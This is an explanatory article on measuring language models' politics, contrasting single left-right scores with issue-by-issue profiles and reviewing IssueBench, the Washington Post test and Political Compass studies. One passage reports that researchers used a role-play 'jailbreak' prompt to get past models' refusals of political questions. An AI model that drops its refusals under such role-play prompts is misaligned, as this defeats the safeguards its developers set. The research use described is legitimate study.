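# Describing a language model's politics issue by issue instead of with one left-right score

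## What a left-right score measures and what it can hide

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about taxes, immigration, abortion and elections, and researchers have asked them opinion survey questions to find out which way their answers lean. Much of this research sums up a model's politics with a left-right score, one number that summarises answers to many political questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, report that studies usually find models to be between moderate and slightly left-leaning, but they doubt this finding. The alternative is an issue profile, which lists a model's stances on separate issues and compares each with the views of a stated group of people. An issue stance is the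 side that a model's output takes on one issue, which can be for, against or balanced.

People often claim that language models are progressive on identity and social questions, such as race, gender and same-sex marriage, but mainstream or cautious on economics, religion and some moral dilemmas. This claim already describes models' politics issue by issue. "Cautious" can mean that a model's output takes a middle position, presents both sides, refuses the question or leaves a consideration out, and these behaviours affect readers differently.

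Some of the evidence concerns the stage of training at which a lean appears, and it involves three kinds of model. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as a familiar chatbot, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another model.

### From answers to a number

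The British Social Attitudes survey, a long-running study of public opinion in the United Kingdom, calculates a left-right score by about the simplest method there is, averaging each person's responses to five statements. *BSA 43* (Carabat, Todd and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the survey's latest round, describes the scale. One statement is that government should redistribute income from the better off to the less well-off; another is that there is one law for the rich and one for the poor. Respondents choose among five options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", scored from 1 for the most left-wing to 5 for the most right-wing, with "neither agree nor disagree" as 3. A person who strongly agrees with two statements, agrees with two more and is neutral on the last scores (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, well to the left.

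In general, if *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the coded answers and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights, the score is (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ). The British survey gives every item the same weight, while other designs give some questions more weight.

The average makes sense only if one underlying attitude drives the answers to all the questions. Carabat and colleagues check this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 as the answers to a set of items move together, and find 0.82 for the left-right scale. This shows that answers to the five statements moved together among people in the United Kingdom in 2025, but they may not do so in a language model's output.

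How researchers treat missing answers matters more for models than for people, because chatbots often decline political questions. Carabat and colleagues drop anyone with more than two missing answers on the left-right scale. For everyone else, they count each "Don't know" as a 3, the midpoint, and replace a blank with the respondent's own average. Someone who gives three strongly left-wing answers and two "Don't knows" scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, the same as the person above, who gave an opinion on every question. If the same respondent had left those two questions blank, the score would have been 1.0. Coding a chatbot's refusals as midpoints likewise moves its score toward the center.

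Wording can also distort the score. On this scale, agreement is always the left-wing answer, so a respondent who strongly agrees with every statement scores at the far left, whatever the statements are about.

### Why a second axis helps only partly

Many people combine left-wing views on the economy with conservative views on crime or the family, or the reverse, and a single axis can't represent these combinations. Two-axis tests therefore score economic and social questions separately. The Political Compass, an online test that researchers have often given to language models, works this way. The British survey also has a second scale, from libertarian to authoritarian, with six statements on topics such as prison sentences, the death penalty, obedience at school and censorship.

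Each axis is still an average, though, so it can also hide opposing views on different issues. A person who favours the death penalty and detests censorship can come out in the middle of the British social scale. That scale also has no item on abortion, race or same-sex marriage, so a "libertarian" score on it doesn't directly measure views on the identity questions central to the claim about models. Because agreement is the authoritarian answer to all six statements, a respondent who strongly agrees with everything comes out as a left-wing authoritarian.

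In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that single-axis scales treat political bias as a fixed, abstract trait and so miss how a model's responses change with the issue. They propose two axes instead, one for partisan leaning on highly polarised topics such as abortion and immigration, and one for the degree of engagement with less polarised topics such as climate change and foreign policy. A two-dimensional scale therefore need not use economic and social axes.

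### What "ideology" means for a program

Aldahoul and colleagues use "ideology" to mean a fairly stable pattern in the positions that a model's output expresses, without claiming that the model believes them. They point out that political scientists treat legislators in much the same way, inferring ideology from recorded votes without knowing what the legislators think. They also avoid the phrase "political bias", because bias means distance from neutrality and there is no agreed definition of political neutrality.

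In an issue profile, a researcher compares the model's answers with those of a benchmark group, which may be voters, party members or legislators. The choice of group changes the result. For example, the same stance on state-funded health care can be left-wing compared with the views of American voters but unremarkable compared with those of British voters.

The comparison with people has limits. Aldahoul and colleagues list several pressures that push human opinions towards coherence: the discomfort of holding conflicting views, loyalty to a party, and the wish to look consistent in public. None of these acts on a language model. Any consistency in its answers is a by-product of the training text and of later training that favours reasonable-sounding replies. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question and on any role assigned in the instructions, so a profile describes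 how the model answers under a particular wording and role.

### Constraint

How well one number can summarise many opinions depends on how well a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) calls this predictability "constraint". For example, an observer may guess that someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, also opposes nationalisation and steeply progressive income taxes. If such guesses are usually right, constraint is high and a single score loses little information.

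Converse tested this in 1958 on candidates for the United States Congress and a cross-section of the electorate. He measured how strongly answers to each pair of questions were associated, with 0 meaning no association. Across domestic issues, the average was 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among the public. The association between views on employment policy and on federal housing, for instance, was 0.59 among candidates and 0.08 among the public. He also noted that citizens who wanted more government welfare services tended to be keener than other citizens on cutting taxes.

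Converse argued that logic accounts for little of the constraint that does exist among people's opinions. People mostly learn from others which opinions belong together, and the bundles shift over time. The American temperance movement was a natural partner of the small-town Republican right by the 1960s, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. A model's output can therefore be progressive on gender and conventional on taxation without contradiction. In Converse's terms, the claim about models is that their stances on social questions are a poor guide to their stances on economic ones.

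### Three kinds of moderate

A middling score is hard to interpret when people's opinions on one issue only weakly predict their opinions on others. A person can get one by holding middling opinions on most issues, by having no real opinions and answering more or less at random, or by holding strong positions on opposite sides of different issues that average out. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that citizens' ideology scores measure consistency, meaning how often a person's preferred policies are liberal or conservative. If so, a score near the centre doesn't show whether the policies themselves are moderate.

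Political scientists disagree about which kind of moderate is most common. In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) argue that it is the genuine centrist, whose mixed answers follow a predictable pattern. A centrist will oppose a minimum wage of $20 an hour, which looks conservative, and also oppose cutting it to $5, which looks liberal. If three questions are ordered so that anyone on the left-right line who answers one conservatively also answers the later ones conservatively, only four of the eight possible sets of answers fit the line: all liberal, all conservative, and the two that switch once from liberal to conservative. A person who answers conservative, liberal, liberal does not fit.

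Fowler and colleagues built a statistical model that sorts respondents into three types on this principle. For the first type, the respondent's position on a hidden left-right line determines the chance of a given answer. The second type, which they name after Converse, has real views that do not follow the line. The third answers as if at random. Across 285,485 responses to American surveys, they estimated the shares at 72.8, 20.7 and 6.5 percent. The second type looked distinctive in the 2016 to 2018 surveys, where 93 percent opposed using Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for abortions, but only 19 percent opposed a higher minimum wage. On questions that the sorting had not used, centrists of the first type were less likely than liberals or conservatives of that type to hold positions shared by fewer than 35 percent of respondents.

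Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, attribute the large first group to the design of the statistical model. The model lets people of the first type fall anywhere along a line, but it treats everyone of the second type as equally likely to answer "yes" to any given question, so they form a single point. More respondents will lie near a line than near a point, whatever their politics. If libertarians fill the second category, for example, voters with the opposite mix of views don't fit it, and the model counts most of them as centrists on the line.

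Broockman and Lauderdale tested the procedure on simulated voters whose true views they controlled. One group of 5,000 had views in 15 policy areas, with no connection between the areas. The procedure still placed about three-quarters of them on the left-right line, disproportionately in its middle. In another test, the simulated data kept the correlations of the real surveys but contained only one type of respondent, and the procedure placed about the same share of people on the line as before. The 72.8 percent therefore cannot show how many voters are of each type.

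This does not show that most moderates hold offsetting positions, but Broockman and Lauderdale cite other evidence that points that way. In earlier work, a single dimension explained only about 30 percent of the variation in opinions, and on the typical issue, 18 percent of voters backed a policy more moderate than those of both parties. They concede that such studies define their quantities differently. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) reported that Blue Rose Research had asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party, and that most self-described moderates fell into left, right, affordability-focused or anti-system groups rather than centrist ones. But people who call themselves moderate are not necessarily the people who score as moderate on a questionnaire.

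For work on language models, the useful part of the dispute is the point that a yes-or-no question cannot reveal a moderate view, because moderates give the same answer as everyone else on their side. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend offering several graded options on each issue and asking the same questions at several points in time. This is slow and expensive with human panels, but a researcher can put a graded question to a model a hundred times in an afternoon.

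### Three models that score zero

Suppose three models answer eight questions, four economic and four social. A strong left-wing answer scores −2, a neutral answer 0 and a strong right-wing answer +2. The researcher also scores refusals as 0 and gives every question equal weight.

| Proposal | Left-wing answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | for | 0 | refusal (0) | −2 |
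| Tax large fortunes every year | for | 0 | refusal (0) | −2 |
| Cap rents by law | for | 0 | refusal (0) | +2 |
| Take the railways into public ownership | for | 0 | refusal (0) | +2 |
| Let same-sex couples marry | for | 0 | refusal (0) | −2 |
| Favour minorities in university admissions | for | 0 | refusal (0) | −2 |
| Use the death penalty for murder | against | 0 | refusal (0) | +2 |
| Ban most abortions | against | 0 | refusal (0) | +2 |
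| **Total** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

All three models get a perfectly moderate score. A two-axis test would not separate them either, because Model C's answers cancel out within both the economic and the social questions. The British survey's rule on missing answers would at least have excluded Model B. A measure of spread would distinguish Model C, whose answers all lie two points from the centre, but it would not show on which issues the model leans left and on which it leans right.

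Model C's zero also depends on which questions the researcher included. Without the questions on rents and railways, its average would have been −4 / 6, or about −0.67, and it would have been classified as left-leaning. Models A and B would have stayed at zero. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the real models they tested appear moderate mostly because, as with Model C, their left-wing and right-wing answers offset each other.

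A tenant who asks three models whether the city should cap rents gets three different replies. Model A's reply weighs security for tenants against the risk that landlords build less, and recommends neither course. Model B's is a polite refusal. Model C's is a firm case against the cap. If the tenant asked about the minimum wage instead, the first two replies would be much the same, but Model C's would be an equally firm case for the left-wing side. Model C's answers are moderate only on average, and most users would never see that average because few people ask a chatbot all eight questions.

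## Measuring a model's stance on each issue

A single answer about rent control is weak evidence of a model's stance, because the answer depends partly on chance and partly on how the user words the prompt. Researchers therefore build an issue profile from many outputs on each issue. They choose the issues, write prompts about them, run the prompts through the model, label the stance of each output and combine the labels into one number per issue. Then they compare that number with the views of a benchmark group.

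*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the largest project of this kind. It measures default stances, meaning the side a model's text takes when the user hasn't asked for one, using about 2.49 million English prompts that ask for help with writing.

### Choosing the issues and writing the prompts

Most earlier studies borrowed multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys or the Political Compass. Röttger and colleagues started instead from what people type into chatbots. They pooled the opening prompts of about 1.77 million real conversations and filtered out non-English prompts, programming questions and similar material, which left about 408,000. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to find about 32,000 prompts that touched on politics, and software to group these by similarity. They discarded spam and other unusable groups, then drew one issue from each of the remaining 212.

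The issues include capitalism, the legalisation of marijuana and the Yugoslav Wars. Twenty-five concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism, on which few people would want a neutral text. The issues come from what users of these chatbots wrote about, so they aren't a balanced sample of political disputes in any one country.

The wording of the prompts also came from users. Four graduate students went through 8,700 requests for writing help and replaced the subject of each with a blank. They deleted any words that called for a particular slant, so a request for a "positive" poem about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a poem about the blank. They left spelling mistakes in. This produced 3,916 different templates for texts ranging from school essays to spy films.

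Each issue has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues, 3 versions and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates in their experiments, so each model wrote at least 1,000 texts on every neutrally worded issue. They later found that 250 templates with one response each would have given almost the same profile at about a twentieth of the cost.

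### Labelling the texts

Every text receives one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. A text is "only pro" if it makes only favorable points about the issue. One brief mention of a drawback makes it "mostly pro". The neutral label doesn't distinguish between two forms of caution, a flat description that takes no position and an essay that weighs arguments on each side.

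The experiments produced almost 26 million texts, too many for people to read, so Röttger and colleagues had another language model, Llama-3.1 70B, label them. To check its labels, two of the researchers first labelled 500 texts by hand, and they disagreed on only 14. Llama's labels matched the human ones with a macro F1 of 0.77. F1 measures accuracy on a single label as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of texts given the label that should have it, and recall *R* is the share of texts needing the label that were given it. Macro F1 is the unweighted average F1 over the six labels, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

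In most of its errors, Llama confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raises the score to 0.88. Of the 347 hand-labelled texts that took a side, Llama put just three on the opposite side. It did worse on neutral texts, labelling 39 of 93 as taking a side, which could make a balanced model look opinionated. But in a second check, on 900 texts from the main experiments, Llama labelled 156 texts as neutral and the human annotator labelled 157, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

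### Calculating the net stance

To compare models with voters, Röttger and colleagues reduce the labels on each issue to a net stance:

net stance = (texts in favour − texts against) / all texts

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts about legalising same-sex marriage. Of these, 600 are only favourable, 340 are mostly favourable, 50 are neutral and 10 are mostly opposed. Its net stance is (940 − 10) / 1,000 = +0.93. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested scored between +0.91 and +0.95 on this issue.

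The same calculation works for voters. The data come from iSideWith, a website where visitors answer yes-or-no questions on political issues, and the benchmark groups are American visitors who call themselves Democrats or Republicans. On same-sex marriage, 94 percent of the Democrats were in favour and 6 percent against, which gives 0.94 − 0.06 = +0.88. Elsewhere in the same paper, Röttger and colleagues give the Democratic figure as +0.96, which would require 98 percent support. The models are slightly more favourable than Democrats if the figure is +0.88, and slightly less favourable or about level if it is +0.96. The Republican figure is −0.24 (38 percent in favour and 62 percent against), more than one point below the models.

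A net stance near zero is as ambiguous as a middling left-right score. A model can score zero by writing 1,000 neutral texts, or by writing 500 in favour and 500 against. The website's voters couldn't choose a neutral answer, so a figure near zero for them always means a split. Democrats scored −0.04 on the ethics of the death penalty because 48 percent were on one side and 52 percent on the other. The models scored about −0.5 on the same issue, which could mean that half of a model's texts opposed the death penalty and the rest were neutral, or that three-quarters opposed it and a quarter supported it. A reader would notice the difference, so the full spread of labels is worth publishing next to the net stance.

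The last step is to average the gaps. If *m*ᵢ is the model's net stance on issue *i* and *v*ᵢ is the voters', the distance over *n* issues is (|*m*₁ − *v*₁| + … + |*m*ₙ − *v*ₙ|) / *n*, which ranges from 0 to 2. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, being too favourable on one issue doesn't cancel out being too hostile on another.

### The default stances in IssueBench

Röttger and colleagues tested ten models. Eight were versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These eight generated their texts in November 2024. The researchers added DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini in July 2025. The results therefore describe models that were one or two years old by late 2026.

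A model has a majority stance on an issue if at least half of its texts carry the same label. Every model had a majority stance on more than 70 percent of the 212 issues. The number ranged from 156 for the smallest Llama to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. The rule is strict. If 45 percent of a model's texts on an issue are "only pro" and 45 percent are "mostly pro", the model has no majority stance, even though 90 percent of the texts are on the pro side.

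Of GPT-4o-mini's 180 majority stances, 69 were neutral and 111 were either favourable or negative. Some of those 111 were on issues that have little to do with party politics, such as domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion and racism, where the texts were most uniformly negative. But Americans are divided on gender diversity, gender-inclusive language and the reduction of carbon emissions, which were among the issues with the most uniformly favourable texts. The most uniformly neutral texts were about the ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, Democrats and Republicans, and the social effects of AI and social media.

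This partly fits the claim that models are progressive on identity and cautious on moral dilemmas. The wording of the issues may account for some of the contrast, however. "The reduction of carbon emissions" names a proposal, which a writer can support, whereas "the ethics of abortion" names a debate. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because "the ethics of the death penalty" also names a debate and all the models came out against. (What a neutral text on abortion amounts to is a question for the discussion of moral issues.)

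Röttger and colleagues could match only 20 of their 212 issues to questions on iSideWith. On 17 of the 20, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The mean distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans. Every model was closer to Democrats than to American voters as a whole. On eight issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in the progressive direction, so "they write like Democrats" is an imperfect summary even where the data support it best.

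These distances cover only 20 of the 212 issues, and Röttger and colleagues don't claim that those 20 represent American politics. The people in the benchmark group also chose to take a political quiz, so they probably follow politics more closely than most voters and may hold more partisan views. If so, Democrats and Republicans in a representative sample would be closer together, and the gap between 0.27 and 0.77 might shrink.

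A default stance also matters when a user asks for a side. GPT-4o-mini mostly complied. Its texts were consistently favourable on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt was positive and consistently unfavourable on 197 when it was negative. Many of these texts still mentioned the other side, which the user hadn't asked for. Across the ten models, when the default texts on an issue were more one-sidedly favourable, the models produced fewer one-sidedly critical texts on request (a correlation of −0.58). Someone who wants an essay against gender-inclusive language can therefore expect more hedging than someone who wants one in favour.

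### How similar the profiles are

Röttger and colleagues found the ten profiles very similar. They compared each pair of models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models divide their texts among the six labels in the same proportions and 1 when they have no label in common. The divergence is ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* / *m*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of the two models' texts with a given label, *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and each sum runs over the labels. Averaged over all the issues, the divergence was below 0.03 for every pair.

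If one model writes 60 percent favourable and 40 percent neutral texts on an issue, and another writes 40 percent favourable and 60 percent neutral, the divergence is about 0.029. So the least similar pair could still have differed by about 20 points on a typical issue. Models from the same family were much closer, with divergences below 0.01.

The models differed most on Chinese politics. On internet restrictions in China, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek often wrote neutral texts, while the other models' texts were clearly negative. On China's political system, the two Chinese models wrote favourable texts most often and almost never wrote critical ones.

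Lim and Röttger (2026) followed this up in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They drew 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China from about 13,000 news articles, combined them with 100 of the IssueBench templates, and gave every prompt to four models in both English and Chinese. The table shows the net stance on the China-related issues, calculated from the paper's reported shares of each label.

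| Model | Developed in | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | −0.22 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.3 | United States | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −0.18 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-3 | China | −0.14 | +0.28 |

In English all four models leaned against, and they differed little. In Chinese all four were more favourable, and three of them leaned in favour. Lim and Röttger found that across the whole set of issues the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the developer's country, although on American issues the developer's country usually mattered more. A model's issue profile measured in English may therefore not describe the answers it gives to someone writing in Chinese.

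The table pools 30 issues, which is risky because being "in favour" can mean opposite things on different issues. The American list includes "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", and a text in favour of that is unfriendly to the United States. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) raises the same problem about a test of six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election campaign. No model wrote a majority of texts against any of the neutrally worded issues, but that may only reflect how the researchers phrased the propositions. The propositions point in various political directions, so "pro" doesn't mean left-wing.

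The Swedish results are less uniform than IssueBench's. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok's were mostly "only pro" on 50 issues, and DeepSeek's were on 38.

Models can differ more when asked directly for their opinions. *MillStone* (2025) found that models agreed almost unanimously on 26 controversial issues, about a quarter of its list, but on 12 others at least two models differed by more than 80 points. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side in over 30 percent of its responses on 19 issues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) also found that nine models often took opposing stances on 24 sensitive issues. The near-identical profiles in IssueBench therefore describe ten particular models doing one kind of task.

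### A score that combines direction with consistency

A model that gives a Democratic answer on one run and a Republican answer on the next can look neutral on average. Peng and colleagues designed a score to deal with this. They asked 43 models, released between April 2023 and September 2024, multiple-choice questions on the presidential race, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. They put each question ten times and coded every answer as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. The first part of the score is

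direction = (Democratic answers − Republican answers) / all answers

The direction score resembles the net stance, except that its sign represents a party rather than support or opposition. A model that opposes using the army to stop illegal border crossings gets a negative net stance on that proposal but a positive direction score. Coding by party lets researchers add up answers on different issues, but they must first decide which party each answer belongs to.

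The second part measures how scattered the answers are, using the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the share of answers in one of the three categories. Entropy is 0 if all the answers fall in one category and log₂ 3, about 1.58, if they are spread evenly. The final score is direction × (1 − *H* / log₂ 3).

If all ten answers are Democratic, the score is 1. If nine are Democratic and one is Republican, the direction is 0.8, the entropy is 0.47 and the score is 0.56. If eight are Democratic and two are neutral, the direction is still 0.8, but the entropy is 0.72 and the score is 0.44. The score is lower in this last case, even though no answer is Republican, because the formula penalises any scatter, including scatter between a party's position and neutrality.

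A zero on this score is also ambiguous, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. It can come from ten neutral answers or from five Democratic and five Republican ones.

Across the 41 models with usable answers, scores averaged 0.23 and ranged from −0.39 for Google's Gemma-2 to 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues classed 12 models as centre-right, 19 as centre-left and 10 as left-leaning. They counted a score of exactly 0 as centre-left, so a model that answered every question neutrally would have joined that group. Even so, the range of scores shows more variety than IssueBench found.

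Part of the variety may come from missing answers. On average, the models gave valid responses 66 percent of the time (76 percent for models with public weights and 45 percent for closed commercial ones). When a model refused, Peng and colleagues tried again with a "jailbreak", a prompt that tells the model to play a character without restrictions, and left the answer out if that also failed. This avoids counting refusals as moderate opinions, but it means two models' scores can be based on different questions.

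### Asking readers to judge the slant

The methods described so far rely on researchers or software to decide which side a text takes. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked readers to decide instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the responses to more than 10,000 people in the United States, who made 180,126 judgments of political slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

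On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant four times as large as Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company advertises its output as unbiased. On average, readers saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral.

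When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition because human life is always valuable. The response didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. Under the IssueBench rules, it would probably be labeled "only con". When the researchers told models to adopt a neutral stance, readers saw less slant and rated the responses higher.

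Readers can notice things that a stance label misses, such as tone or the choice of examples, but they may also see slant in an accurate statement. Hall acknowledges this weakness of the method and adds that some facts and principles may need to take priority over how slanted an answer appears. The result also depends on who the readers are, much as an issue profile depends on the benchmark group.

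### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a simpler test of newer models. It asked six chatbots political questions designed by researchers and limited each answer to 30 words. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, a reporter then scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. GPT-5.5 gave only one purely right-leaning answer, which made up 3 percent of its total, so there must have been about 30 questions.

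The table shows the published shares in percent, with a left-right score added in the last column. Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a right-wing social network.

| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Left only minus right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 3 | +77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 23 | 7 | +63 |
| Arya | 50 | 47 | 3 | +47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 57 | 0 | +43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 27 | 33 | +7 |
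| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 93 | 0 | +7 |

Grok and Gemini have the same left-right score, and Mediaite calls them by far the most balanced of the six. But Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers, while Grok took a single side in 73 percent. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Grok's one-sided answers split fairly evenly between left and right. Gemini therefore resembles Model A in the earlier example, and Grok is close to Model C.

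The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok, unlike the other chatbots, took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, although many of its other answers leaned left. This is a clear exception to the claim that models are progressive on identity. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, since the position matches the public views of Elon Musk, who promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. The match makes intervention plausible, but it isn't direct evidence of how xAI trained the model. GPT-5.5 was hardly cautious on economics, since it backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer.

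The obvious objection to the test is the word limit. Thirty words leave little room for two arguments, and few people ask a chatbot about abortion or taxes on those terms. An answer that would have covered both sides in three paragraphs may shrink to the stronger side in one sentence. An informal rerun of the test bears this out. When the limit was gone, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell from about 80 percent to 62, and without any of the Post's instructions on style it fell to 34. (Other language models scored these answers, whereas a reporter had scored the Post's.)

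In the Post's defence, all six models faced the same length limit, and Gemini still fitted both sides into nearly every answer, so brevity alone can't explain the differences between models. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 left out the right-wing side 24 times and the left-wing side once. A model with no lean and room for only one argument should pick each side about equally often, at least when the questions are balanced. The test is therefore better evidence of which way a model leans, and of how models compare, than of how often users will get a one-sided answer.

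The balance of the questions is less certain. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many Republicans would presumably say no as well, so rejecting conquest is weak evidence of a left-wing lean. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and a two-sided answer isn't obviously better there.

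The Post's labels also treat lopsided answers as balanced. A reply with nine sentences against the death penalty and one saying that it deters crime counts as two-sided under the Post's rule, because it contains both positions. The IssueBench rule labels the same reply "mostly con", and the net stance counts it as fully opposed. Gemini could therefore still lean to one side within the 93 percent of its answers that the Post labeled two-sided.

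The companies' own measures use different rules. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, such as a personal opinion from the model or uneven coverage of the two sides. This can be consistent with the Post's 80 percent, which covers a different model and only political questions, while OpenAI's figure includes the many conversations unrelated to politics. Anthropic tests whether its model Claude engages with opposing viewpoints in equal depth and quality. A model could do well on that test by writing equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, and still favour the tax when a user asks for neither.

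## Economic questions compared with social and identity questions

Early research gives some support to the idea that models are progressive on social questions but mainstream on economic ones, though it mostly tested models that few people still use. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave the Political Compass test to 14 models, from Google's BERT (2018) to GPT-4. The test asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 statements, such as that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit for its shareholders, or that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. It converts the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

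On average, the models were 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis and only 0.87 on the economic one. Feng and colleagues suggest that social media contain more discussion of social issues, because people need more background knowledge to argue about economics, and that the models learned this emphasis from their training text.

These averages ignore the sign of each score, so they don't show whether the models leaned progressive or conservative on social questions. The 14 models fell in all four quarters of the political compass, and BERT and its variants were more socially conservative than the GPT models. The models' answers also differed on economics. For example, GPT-2's answers supported taxing the rich, while those from two versions of GPT-3 opposed it.

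In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues replaced the two axes with eight policy areas. They took statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, where parties and voters answer the same questions. They counted a model's answer only if it stayed the same when they reworded the statement and reversed when they negated it. The larger models, such as GPT-3.5 and the biggest version of Llama 2, favoured the left-wing positions of environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society. They also favoured law and order, a right-wing position, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy.

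The models leaned left on welfare, an economic issue, and leaned right or not at all on migration and law and order, which are usually classed as social issues. This result doesn't match the supposed split between social and economic questions either.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) applies the same eight categories to open models, including the more recent OLMo 3. These models still favoured welfare, and they opposed free-market economic policy and restrictive financial policy (roughly, tight limits on public spending). Most also opposed restrictive migration policy. Nearly all had only a very weak stance on law and order, so the one clear right-wing result from 2024 did not reappear.

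### Newer models on the Political Compass

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to five chat models, four times each. The table shows the average scores in English.

| Model | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −6.09 |
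| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.03 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −5.35 |
| **Average** | **−5.64** | **−5.32** |

All five models are well to the left on economics and well towards the libertarian end on social questions. If anything, the average economic score is further from the centre. Even GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five, is further left on economics than its social score would suggest. OpenAI's later models moved more than two points on the social axis and hardly at all on the economic one, so the economic lean of OpenAI's models came first and their social lean later grew to match it.

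The scores in *POW* (2025) follow a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini scored −6.2 on economics and −6.3 on social questions. The models nearest the right, Cohere's Command (1.4) and Claude 2.1 (0.4), were close to the centre on economics. Later models from most companies were further left on both axes than earlier ones.

The contrast with Feng and colleagues is partly due to the kind of model tested. Most of their 14 models were base models or older systems that fill in missing words, whereas these are chatbots with further training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) likewise reports that, on three political tests including the Political Compass, chat models scored left of centre on both axes and base models scored near the centre. However, base models often answer such tests incoherently, and incoherent answers tend to average out to a central score.

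The results apply to English. In French, GPT-3.5 scored −0.87 on economics and +0.31 on social questions, and GPT-5.2 scored further left on both axes than it did in English.

### How the test builds its two scores

The test's owners don't publish how they calculate the score on each axis, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 sets of random answers to the website and inferred the weight of each answer from the scores it returned. They used 322 sets to estimate the weights and checked them on the other 50, where their formula reproduced the official scores with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

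Each answer adds a fixed amount to one axis. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who used weights from earlier research, write the calculation as

economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

GPT-4o's economic score of −5.68, for example, corresponds to a weighted sum of −48.5.

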